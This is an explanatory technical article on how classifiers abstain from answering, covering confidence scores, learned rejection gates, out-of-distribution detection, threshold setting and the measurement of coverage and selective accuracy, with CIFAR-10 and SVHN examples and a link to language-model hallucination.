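# Abstaining when uncertain: how classifiers decline to answer, how this is measured, and how far rejection of SVHN images generalises

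## What abstention is and why it is proposed against hallucination

In machine learning, abstention means that a model returns no answer for some inputs. Researchers also call it rejection, or the reject option. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to two 1970 papers, one by Chow and one by Hellman, and attribute the renewed interest in it to the spread of applications. In medical diagnosis, for example, a wrong answer can do serious harm, and a case that the model declines can go to a doctor instead.

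A more recent reason for abstention is that language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they give confident, plausible and false outputs without a sufficient basis for an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. This proposal is attractive because the model doesn't need to have every answer, as long as the model, or a rule attached to it, can separate the questions it can answer from the ones it can't.

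### What a classifier outputs

A standard example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The set has 6,000 photographs in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train the classifier on 50,000 photographs and test it on the other 10,000.

The classifier is usually a neural network. It takes in the pixel values and computes one raw score per class, which engineers call a logit. A function named the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

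$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. For example, if a smaller classifier with three classes, cat, ship and truck, computes logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph, the softmax converts them to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the classifier answers "cat".

The probabilities add up to 100% over the listed classes, so none is left for "none of these". The softmax also depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same 93.6% for "cat" as before, though all three are ten points lower. If a strange picture matches every class badly, but one slightly less badly, the probabilities can look the same as they would for a clear photograph of a cat.

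SVHN, the Street View House Numbers dataset, consists of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house fronts. It has 73,257 training pictures, 26,032 test pictures and about 531,000 easier extra ones, labelled from 0 to 9. Each picture has one digit in the middle, often with parts of the neighbouring digits at the edges. The pictures are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels, the same as CIFAR-10's, so a CIFAR-10 classifier can process them. A trained network produces a score for any input of the right dimensions, whether or not the score is reliable (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023, *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*). The classifier therefore labels a photograph of the number 7 as a truck, a bird or another of its ten classes.

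### Forced guesses in pictures and in text

The same thing seems to happen with language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew it. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

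The image classifier had no basis for a label but returned one of its ten classes anyway, and the language model likewise gave a date it had no basis for. Both outputs have the right form, and nothing distinguishes them from well-grounded answers. On this view, the error comes from a forced choice, and the remedy is to add another option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) formalises abstention in this way, by adding a label for rejection to the existing ones.

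The analogy is weak in one respect, because a plain classifier has no way to decline, while a language model can output "I don't know" like any other string of words. The birthday prompt practically invited it not to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to training and to scoring that rewards guesses. So the language model could abstain in principle but lacked a reliable tendency to do so. The analogy alone can't show whether a method that makes an image classifier reject house numbers would also stop a language model from inventing birthdays. That needs to be tested by experiment.

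### The selective classifier

The usual formal description comes from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Geifman and El-Yaniv. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ is an ordinary classifier, which assigns a class to every input. The gate $g$ takes the same input and outputs 1 or 0. The system answers $f(x)$ if $g(x) = 1$ and abstains if $g(x) = 0$.

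The gate usually has two parts: a confidence score, which should be higher when $f$ is more likely to be right, and a threshold that the score has to pass (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*). A widely used score is the largest softmax probability. Different people can build the predictor and the gate at different times. Most of the papers that Hasan and colleagues reviewed leave the trained network unchanged and build the gate from its outputs. Others train both together, which lets the network adapt to the option of declining but requires training a new model.

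Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the gate accepts. Gated accuracy is the share of accepted inputs that the predictor answers correctly. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (Jung and Lau, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 inputs. The gate accepts 7,600 of them and the predictor gets 380 of those wrong, so coverage is 76% and gated accuracy is 95%. Gated accuracy doesn't depend on how the predictor would have done on the 2,400 rejected inputs.

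High gated accuracy is therefore easy to achieve if coverage doesn't matter. A gate that lets through only the hundred easiest pictures may score 100% and be useless. A gate may also refuse many questions and still let through many wrong answers. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested a gate on a diffusion language model (one that refines a whole passage over several steps) solving 400 arithmetic word problems with noise added to the text. The model was right 37.2% of the time when it answered everything. With the gate reading the model's internal activations, accuracy rose to 44.3% at 70% coverage, 50.5% at half coverage and 53.3% at 30%. Abstention can only select among the answers that the predictor already gives. The gate did select better ones, but even at 30% coverage almost half of them were wrong.

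"Gated accuracy" is a nonstandard term for what is most commonly called selective accuracy, the name Rabanser (2025) uses in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Many papers report one minus selective accuracy, which they call selective risk. Jung and Lau write "core accuracy", where the core is the region of inputs their gate accepts. *Unsure but Certain* uses "retained accuracy", and *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) uses "answered accuracy". *Odds Law* (2026) measures reliability on "committed" answers, so "committed accuracy" would be the same quantity.

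Measures with similar names can also differ in what they count. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a model to decide whether two things are connected or to abstain, reports a "three-way accuracy" that counts a refusal as correct if the input was ambiguous and as wrong otherwise, whereas gated accuracy ignores refusals. The "unsafe-answer rate" in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* divides the wrong answers by all inputs, including the rejected ones. In the example of 10,000 inputs, 380 wrong answers are 5% of the accepted inputs but only 3.8% of the total, so it is safest to check the denominator of any such figure.

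### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity, which means the input lies in a region where the model can't recover the right relation between inputs and labels. The classes may overlap there, so that two pictures with nearly the same pixels show different animals, or the input may lack the information that would decide the case. Hendrickx and colleagues also count cases where the model is too simple for the true pattern, such as a straight line drawn between classes whose real boundary is curved. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem in any of these cases. Ruggieri and Pugnana use "ambiguity" more narrowly, for randomness in the labels themselves, and treat a badly chosen model as a separate matter.

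The other reason to abstain is novelty, when the input is too unlike anything in the training data. No training set contains every situation. Sensors break, the world changes after training, and attackers build inputs to mislead the classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a healthcare system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. The model may make a confident prediction from such a patient's symptoms, but nobody has checked whether the pattern it learned from older patients still holds.

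At 32 by 32 pixels, some CIFAR-10 pictures are ambiguous to people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the votes of human annotators with those of eight classifiers and found that people disagreed most about deer and cats. A threshold of 0.95 on the classifiers' average prediction score accepted 84% of the test pictures. On these pictures, disagreement among the classifiers was only 0.009, where 0 means full agreement, while disagreement among people was 0.057, about six times as high. Most of the pictures that people found ambiguous passed the threshold, so the system would have classified them automatically. A high score is therefore a poor sign that a picture is clear, although human disagreement doesn't prove that the classifiers were wrong, since each picture still has an official label.

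The two reasons for abstaining require different evidence. To detect ambiguity, a gate needs information about the predictor, such as whether its top two classes are nearly tied. To detect novelty, a gate can compare the input with the training data without using the predictor. A gate that relies on the largest softmax probability mainly detects ambiguity, because it rejects pictures close to the boundary between two classes. A novel picture may be far from any boundary. For example, it can be well on the "truck" side, in a region with no training pictures, and still get a high probability for "truck".

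The distinction between novelty and ambiguity also matters for the analogy with hallucination. A house number is a clear case of novelty, but an unknown birthday is harder to categorise. OpenAI makes a comparison with labelling photographs of pets with each pet's date of birth. Any classifier, however advanced, would make errors at this because birthdays are essentially random. The photographs are ordinary and only the label is unavailable, which looks like ambiguity caused by missing information. A question about a person's birthday that never appeared in the training text has features of both novelty and ambiguity. Its form is familiar, so it isn't novel in the way a house number is, yet one more document could have supplied the answer. A gate that is very good at detecting unfamiliar-looking inputs might still let the birthday question through.

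### Semantic and covariate shift

Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. There are two kinds of OOD input, and a gate should handle them differently.

Semantic shift means that the input belongs to none of the model's classes, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier is given a picture of the house number 7. Every label is wrong, so the only good response is to abstain, and accuracy has no meaning. Jung and Lau use SVHN in this way. They don't use its digit labels and report only how many of the pictures their gate accepts and rejects.

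Covariate shift means that the input looks different but still belongs to a known class. The correct label for a blurred photograph of a frog is still "frog", and the classifier may well still predict it. Jung and Lau test this kind of shift with CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 test pictures with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. They can report gated accuracy on it because the labels haven't changed. A gate that rejects every blurred frog makes no errors on them, but it also discards those the predictor would have classified correctly. A good gate accepts a slightly blurred frog and starts rejecting at about the point where the predictor starts to fail. A house number belongs to none of the known classes, so accepting one is always a mistake.

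## Choosing the score that decides when to abstain

### Chow's rule

If a system had the exact probability of every class, deciding when to abstain would be simple arithmetic. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, judge systems by this cost. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. An answer of $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - P(k \mid x)$, so this is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable class. An abstention costs $c$ whatever the class, so the system should answer only if

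$$1 - \max_k P(k \mid x) \le c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \max_k P(k \mid x) \ge 1 - c.$$

This is Chow's rule, which takes its name from the author of one of the two 1970 papers on rejection.

With $c = 0.05$, the system answers only when the top class has a probability of at least 95%. The cat photograph in the earlier softmax example had 93.6%. If that were the true probability, answering a hundred such photographs would produce 6.4 errors on average, and declining them all would count the same as 5 errors, so the system should decline. At 97%, answering would produce 3 errors on average, so the system should answer.

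Only the ratio of the two costs matters. A clinic that puts the cost of a wrong diagnosis at $2,000 and of a doctor's review at $100 also has $c = 0.05$. If $c$ is high enough, the rule never abstains. With ten classes, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 10%, so a $c$ of 0.9 or more is high enough.

The true probabilities are unknown, so in practice a system uses the softmax probabilities instead. Mao and colleagues warn that this may fail when the classifier isn't calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) points out that modern networks are often overconfident. If the classifier is right on only 90% of the photographs that score 96%, a system with $c = 0.05$ answers them at an average cost of 0.10, twice the cost of abstaining.

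The substitution is worse on inputs unlike the training data, because training fits the softmax to the labels of the training pictures and puts little constraint on its values elsewhere. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard classifiers may make high-confidence predictions even on arbitrary inputs. A house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so there are no correct probabilities over those classes for the softmax to approximate.

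A practical gate therefore uses some other score, which doesn't have to be a probability as long as it ranks inputs correctly. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *COVER* that a strictly increasing recalibration of a score doesn't change which sets of inputs the gate can accept.

### Scores from the outputs of one network

The most common score is the largest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. It needs no computation beyond the prediction itself and works with any trained classifier. Its main weakness, described earlier, is that a novel image far from every decision boundary can score very high. It also discards the rest of the output. Song and colleagues observe that two inputs with the same largest probability can have different runners-up, which may carry information about errors.

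Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable, so the gate rejects inputs with high entropy. Entropy takes as little computation as the largest probability, but it can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the classifier gives one picture probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another 60%, 20% and 20%. If these probabilities are right, the classifier has a 50% chance of error on the first picture and a 40% chance on the second. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.95, so the gate would reject the second picture first, even though the classifier is less likely to get it wrong. Entropy also shares the largest probability's weakness on novel inputs, because both depend only on the softmax.

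*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, a reply to work that favours softmax scores, points out that these scores are sensitive to the scale of the logits and proposes scores based on margins between raw logits instead. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another image logits of 10, 8.5 and 8.5. The top softmax probabilities are 73% for the first image and 69% for the second. Doubling every logit changes them to 88% and 91%, which reverses their order even though the predicted classes stay the same. The gap between the top two logits is larger for the second image both before doubling (1.5 against 1) and after (3 against 2). *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) also aims to replace a trained classifier's confidence score without retraining the classifier.

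The energy score restores information that the softmax removes. It uses the logarithm of the sum that stands in the softmax's denominator:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Energy is $-S(x)$, where $S(x)$ is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Low energy suggests a familiar input. A picture with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a picture with logits of −6, −9 and −10 both get a 93.6% probability of "cat", but $S$ is 4.07 for the first and −5.93 for the second. A threshold on energy can therefore accept the first picture and reject the second, which matches every class badly. The largest logit is a simpler score that also separates them, since it is 4 for the first and −6 for the second.

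Energy is much worse at detecting ambiguity. If the logits are 4, 4 and 0, cat and ship are tied, yet $S$ rises to 4.70, so the tie scores as safer than the clear cat did. The score also relies on logits being small for unfamiliar inputs. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that certainty measured by the largest logit often increases as inputs move far from the training data. Energy should have the same problem, since $S$ can exceed the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.3 for ten classes.

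Narasimhan and colleagues compared such scores on test sets in which half the pictures came from the training distribution and half were OOD. They penalised each system for every misclassified picture it accepted, and three times as heavily for every OOD picture it accepted, then averaged the penalty over all rates of abstention. With a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, energy did better than the largest softmax probability on five of six kinds of OOD pictures. With a larger network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, it did worse on seven of eight. Which of these two scores works better therefore depends on the network and the data.

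### Disagreement among several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task, usually from different random starting values. Where the data determine the answer, the networks should agree, and where they don't, the networks may fill the gap differently. One measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for $M$ networks with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1,\dots,p_M) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

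The divergence is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 100% and another gives "dog" 100%, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is evenly split and has an entropy of 0.69, so the divergence is 0.69. If both networks give cat and dog 50% each, the average has the same entropy as each prediction, so the divergence is zero. The divergence measures disagreement between the networks but not uncertainty they share, so a gate based on it alone will accept a picture for which every network gives the same uncertain prediction.

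It also misses mistakes that the networks share. Because they learn from the same pictures, they may extend the same wrong pattern to a new one. The eight classifiers in the earlier comparison with human annotators agreed almost completely on many pictures that people disagreed about. An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for every prediction.

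Disagreement between two different models is even harder to interpret, because either one may be wrong. Song and colleagues studied this in sleep staging, where a classifier assigns each 30 seconds of a brain recording to one of five stages. They compared the main classifier with a second model that used hand-designed features. A gate based only on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, accepted 20,639 segments, of which 2,284 were misclassified. A gate based on the main classifier's largest softmax probability accepted 1,467 misclassified segments when it accepted as many segments from each person as the first gate did.

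A simpler way to use an ensemble is to average the networks' largest softmax probabilities. This score still reflects ambiguity but can miss disagreement. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 100% and another gives "dog" 100%, the score is still 100%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) ranked 18 methods by gated error on 44 image and tabular datasets. An ensemble with this score always ranked first, although between 8 and 14 methods were too close to the top for the statistical test to separate them.

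### Distance from the training data

Distance scores address novelty directly. Just before it computes the logits, a network has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, called its features, which researchers treat as a point in space. A Mahalanobis score fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training points of each class and measures how far a new point lies from the nearest class mean:

$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(\phi(x) - \mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(\phi(x) - \mu_k)}$$

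Here $\phi(x)$ is the picture's list of features, $\mu_k$ is the mean for class $k$, and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance, which describes how widely the class spreads in each direction. Because of the covariance, the same distance counts for more in a direction where the class hardly varies. If cats have a standard deviation of 1 along one feature and 0.1 along another, and the two features are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation along the first and five along the second.

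A nearest-neighbour score averages the distances from the new point to the $k$ closest points of a stored validation set, and makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz contrast both approaches with the largest logit. Both give a large distance to an input far from the data, but the system has to compute more for each input or, for nearest neighbours, keep the validation set in memory.

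The distances are only as informative as the features. A classifier tends to discard information it doesn't need to tell its classes apart, and Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that this information may be what would reveal a novel input. If a network distinguishes trucks from animals mainly by straight edges, a house number with strong edges might have features close to those of trucks. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz see an advantage in building the novelty score from scratch, outside the classifier, but this requires training and running another model.

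Distance is also a poor guide to ambiguity. A blurred picture that could show a cat or a dog may lie close to the means of both classes, in a region full of training pictures. Because its distance is short, the classifier answers, even though the two labels are almost equally likely.

### Gates learned in training

Instead of choosing a formula, engineers can train the gate. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this in *SelectiveNet* (2019), two years after their paper on selective classification for deep networks. The network has a shared body and three output parts, or heads. The prediction head $s$ outputs class probabilities, the selection head $k$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a soft gate, and an auxiliary head $v$ learns the ordinary classification task. For a target coverage $t$, training minimises

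$$\alpha\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(x),y)\,k(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[k(x)]} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; t - \mathbb{E}[k(x)]\bigr)^2\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(v(x),y)].$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The fraction is the average loss on accepted inputs, weighted by the soft gate. The squared term penalises coverage below the target, because otherwise the gate could reduce the loss by rejecting almost everything. The auxiliary head trains the shared body on all the pictures, including those the gate rejects. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between these aims.

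Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add an extra class for abstention and treat classification as a horse race. The network spreads its money over the classes and may keep some in reserve, which is the abstention output $p_{\text{abs}}$. If $y$ is the right class and a winning bet pays $o$ times the stake, training maximises the average of

$$\log\left(p_y + \frac{1}{o}\,p_{\text{abs}}\right).$$

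With a payout of 2, a bet with a 40% chance of winning returns only 0.8 of the stake on average, so keeping the money is better. A lower payout makes the network abstain more readily. The payout stays fixed throughout training, and Pugnana and colleagues note that nothing explicitly steers abstention towards the harder examples. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) tries to correct this by mixing the network's own earlier predictions into the training labels. If the predictions keep contradicting an example's label, that example becomes a candidate for abstention.

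Some of the published improvement on CIFAR-10 came from more accurate networks rather than better choices of which pictures to reject. At 90% coverage, *Self-Adaptive Training* reports error rates on accepted pictures of 2.89% for the largest softmax probability, 2.43% for SelectiveNet, 2.19% for Deep Gamblers and 1.93% for its own method. The figures for the older methods come from their original papers, so the networks weren't the same. With no pictures rejected, the *Self-Adaptive Training* network erred on 6.05% of pictures and the plain classifier on 6.79%.

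The concluding remarks of *SelectiveNet* attribute its strength to training the gate and the classifier together. Feng and colleagues (2023) disputed this type of explanation. They took networks trained with learned gates, ignored the gates, and selected inputs by the largest softmax probability instead. Song and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that the gains of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers come mainly from a better-trained classifier, not from the selection mechanism. The experiment separates the two explanations well because it changes only the score and not the predictions.

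Later evidence makes the case for training a gate and a classifier together look even weaker. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, a plain classifier that used its largest softmax probability as the score had the second-lowest average error. Only the ensemble that averages this score over its networks did better. They divided each method's gated error by the error from always guessing the most common class. On two-class tasks with a target coverage of 70%, this ratio was 0.363 for the plain classifier and 0.564 for Deep Gamblers. Feng and colleagues credited the gains from joint training to a better classifier, but that improvement doesn't seem to appear reliably across other kinds of data.

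Learned gates also accepted some classes less often than others. On seven datasets with a rare class, Pugnana and colleagues divided that class's share of accepted inputs by its share of the data. At 70% target coverage, the ratio for SelectiveNet fell to 0.375, so a class with 20% of the data would make up only 7.5% of accepted inputs. The ratio fell below one half for 11 of the 18 methods, so the problem wasn't limited to learned gates.

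A learned score can still help. Song and colleagues left their sleep classifier unchanged and trained a separate score to predict its errors, so a better classifier couldn't explain any gain. The score used 37 numbers, including the probabilities from the main classifier and a second model, and several measures of disagreement such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With a target of at most 5% errors among accepted segments, coverage rose from 31.5% to 48.8%. At equal coverage, errors fell from 1,467 to 867. A learned score that used only the main classifier's outputs left 1,198 errors, so much of the improvement came from the second model. The study covers only 20 people, and in the larger benchmark two other methods that learn an error score came last on tasks with more than two classes. Those methods trained the classifier on half the data and reserved the rest for the score, which may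 explain part of their poor result.

Mao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for keeping the gate separate. In their example, a straight line divides a disc of points. On one side, labels are assigned by coin toss, and on the other, a second straight line separates the two classes perfectly. A linear classifier and a separate linear gate solve this exactly. A single classifier with an added abstention class can't if all its scores are linear, because it abstains only where the abstention score exceeds the highest class score, and this region has the wrong shape. A deep network isn't limited to straight lines, so the example shows only that the added class may require a more complex function.

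Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a classifier could also be given an added class trained on OOD pictures. Narasimhan and colleagues included this method in their tests on CIFAR-100. When the added class was trained on varied web photographs, the average penalty was 0.209 against pictures of places, compared with 0.338 for the largest softmax probability. Against SVHN, the added class gave practically no gain, with 0.303 compared with 0.307. Training on some kinds of OOD pictures may not help the classifier recognise other kinds.

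### Combining ambiguity and novelty

A single score rarely handles both reasons for abstaining because they concern different quantities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz write the probability of a labelled picture as a product:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\;p(x)$$

The factor $p(y \mid x)$ captures ambiguity, and $p(x)$ captures novelty, since it measures how common such a picture is in the training distribution. Either factor is a poor predictor of the other, so a threshold on only one does little to prevent the mistakes associated with the other.

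A common remedy is to reject an input if its novelty score is too high and classify it otherwise. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that, with a poor novelty score, this rule can reject a picture that would have been easy to classify. Narasimhan and colleagues instead derive a rule that weighs both novelty and how clear the label is. They assign a penalty of $c_{\text{in}}$ to rejecting an in-distribution input, $c_{\text{out}}$ to accepting an OOD input, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ to a wrong answer on an in-distribution input. These values also reflect the expected frequency of OOD inputs.

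The derivation extends the one for Chow's rule. Let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of picture $x$ under the two sources, meaning how likely each source is to produce it. Answering risks a wrong label if the picture is in-distribution, and always incurs a cost if it is OOD. Rejecting costs something only if the picture is in-distribution. Comparing the two expected costs and dividing by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the condition for rejection:

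$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\left(1-\max_k P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The system rejects any picture with $P_{\text{in}}(x) = 0$. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the condition depends only on the chance of a wrong label and becomes Chow's rule with $c = c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, it depends only on the ratio of densities, and the system becomes a pure novelty detector.

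Between these extremes, the rule requires more confidence for stranger pictures. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.05$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.15$, a picture with a density ratio of zero passes if its top class has a probability of at least 93.75%. The required probability rises to about 95.6% at a ratio of 0.1 and 97.5% at 0.2. Once the ratio exceeds one third, the system rejects the picture even if the top class has a probability of 100%. A fixed threshold on the softmax can't reproduce this rule, and Narasimhan and colleagues show that the threshold's decisions can be arbitrarily bad.

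Neither the densities nor Chow's probabilities are known, so Narasimhan and colleagues use estimates. One version needs no OOD training data because it uses the largest softmax probability for the label term and an existing novelty score for the density ratio. One such score, the residual score, measures how much of a picture's features lies outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary. With this score and the CIFAR-100 classifier, average cost against pictures of textures was 0.264, compared with 0.344 for the largest softmax probability alone. An older method, SIRC, which multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, reached 0.311 with the same novelty score.

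On ImageNet, the combined rule's performance depended heavily on the novelty score. With the residual score, the rule had the lowest cost on five of eight OOD sets, and against photographs of faces it reduced the cost from 0.241 to 0.145. With a novelty score based on the size of the features, it did worse than the largest softmax probability on all eight. The formula is optimal only for the true densities, so adding a bad estimate of novelty can give worse results than leaving novelty out.

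Narasimhan and colleagues also offer a version that learns both scores from labelled training pictures and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD pictures, such as those a deployed system collects. With pictures of places as the OOD test set, this version's cost was 0.199 when the OOD pictures in the mixture came from the same source, compared with 0.324 for the residual version. When the sources differed, the versions that used no OOD training data often did better.

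Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz propose a different combination, unified uncertainty calibration, which needs no OOD data. It applies any novelty score to a fresh validation set from the training distribution and relabels the 5% of pictures with the highest scores as an extra class, "none of these". It then learns a curve that converts the novelty score into a logit for that class. At deployment, this logit enters the softmax with the ordinary class logits. For example, if the class logits are 4, 1 and 0, a novelty logit of 6 gives "none of these" 87% of the probability, while a novelty logit of 0 gives it under 2%.

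This produces a probability for abstention, whereas reject-or-classify gives only a yes or a no. In a classifier for cows and camels, an output of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for cow, camel and neither indicates an ambiguous animal, while 0.1, 0 and 0.9 indicates something else. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report better results than reject-or-classify on a range of ImageNet tests. The main weakness is that the relabelled 5% are unusual but valid pictures. The curve therefore learns where the training distribution becomes thin, and whether a real OOD picture scores still higher depends on the novelty score. The method also doesn't take the costs of different mistakes as input, so a builder who knows them can use the rule of Narasimhan and colleagues more directly.

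More recently, Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, has proposed building novelty into the softmax itself, mainly for classifiers on top of language models. His function replaces the number $e$ with $2+q$ and multiplies each logit by $d$:

$$p_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d z_i}}{\sum_k (2+q)^{\,d z_k}}$$

The system finds $q$ by going through the training examples, starting with the nearest, and counting how many in a row it classified correctly and with the same label as the new input. $d$ runs from 1 for a close match down to 0 for an input farther away than any in the labelled data. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, no matching neighbours and $d = 1$, the top class gets 84%. At $d = 0.5$ it gets 62%, and at $d = 0$ all three classes get 33%. Confidence therefore falls for an unfamiliar input, however large its logits are. Schmaltz, who works at Reexpress AI, reports that the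 method is more robust to shifted inputs than calibration methods based on the softmax. The method still relies on the network's features to place a novel input far from the training data.

### Matching the score to the situation

The choice of score depends mainly on which inputs the system will receive and what its builder can change. For an already trained classifier used on data similar to its training data, the largest softmax probability is a sensible baseline, and a more elaborate score should be used only if it performs better on held-out data.

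| Situation | Score to try first | Extra cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs, some of them ambiguous | Largest softmax probability | None | Accepts novel inputs far from a boundary |
| Familiar inputs, with computing power to spare | Average of the largest softmax probabilities in an ensemble | Several networks to train and run | Accepts errors that all the networks share, and can miss confident disagreement |
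| Novel inputs likely, access to logits only | Energy or largest logit | None | Accepts ties between classes and novel inputs with large logits |
| Novel inputs likely, access to features | Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | More computation per input, or a stored validation set | Accepts ambiguous inputs and novelty that the features omit |
| Fixed classifier and a second, different model | Learned error score | The second model and labelled data to train the score | May fail on inputs unlike the data that trained the score |
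| Ambiguous and novel inputs, with known costs | Combined rule of Narasimhan and colleagues | A novelty score and a choice of costs | Can do worse than softmax if the novelty score is poor |
| Ambiguous and novel inputs, where a probability of "none of these" is useful | Unified uncertainty calibration | A fresh validation set and a novelty score | Learns from unusual valid inputs, not from real OOD ones |
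| Examples of the expected OOD inputs available | Added abstention class, or the combined rule with learned scores | Collecting OOD inputs and retraining | May accept OOD inputs of other kinds |

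## Setting the threshold and measuring gated accuracy

A confidence score only ranks inputs, so a gate also needs a threshold. The threshold is usually chosen to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping errors within a limit (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026).

### The procedure

1. Set aside labelled data that the classifier hasn't trained on, and divide it into a validation set and a test set.
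2. Fix a target, either a maximum error rate among accepted inputs or a coverage.
3. Compute the score for every validation input and find the threshold that meets the target. If the target is an error rate, take the laxest threshold that meets it.
4. Freeze the classifier, the score and the threshold.
5. Run the system on the test set and report both coverage and gated accuracy.

Training pictures are unsuitable for step 3 because the network has already been fitted to them and makes far fewer errors on them than on new ones. Jung and Lau kept 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures for validation. In one experiment they chose the threshold that accepted about 90% of the validation pictures, and in others they aimed for 95% gated accuracy. A coverage target doesn't need labels, since the threshold for 90% coverage is the score that 10% of validation inputs fall below.

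For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the two numbers to report are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i), \qquad \text{gated accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the predictor and the gate, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gated accuracy is undefined if the gate rejects everything.

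Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 test images, so its accuracy without a gate is 95%. The gate rejects 1,000 images, and the classifier is wrong on 300 of them. Coverage is 9,000/10,000, or 90%. The classifier is wrong on 200 of the 9,000 accepted images and right on the other 8,800, so gated accuracy is 8,800/9,000, or 97.8%.

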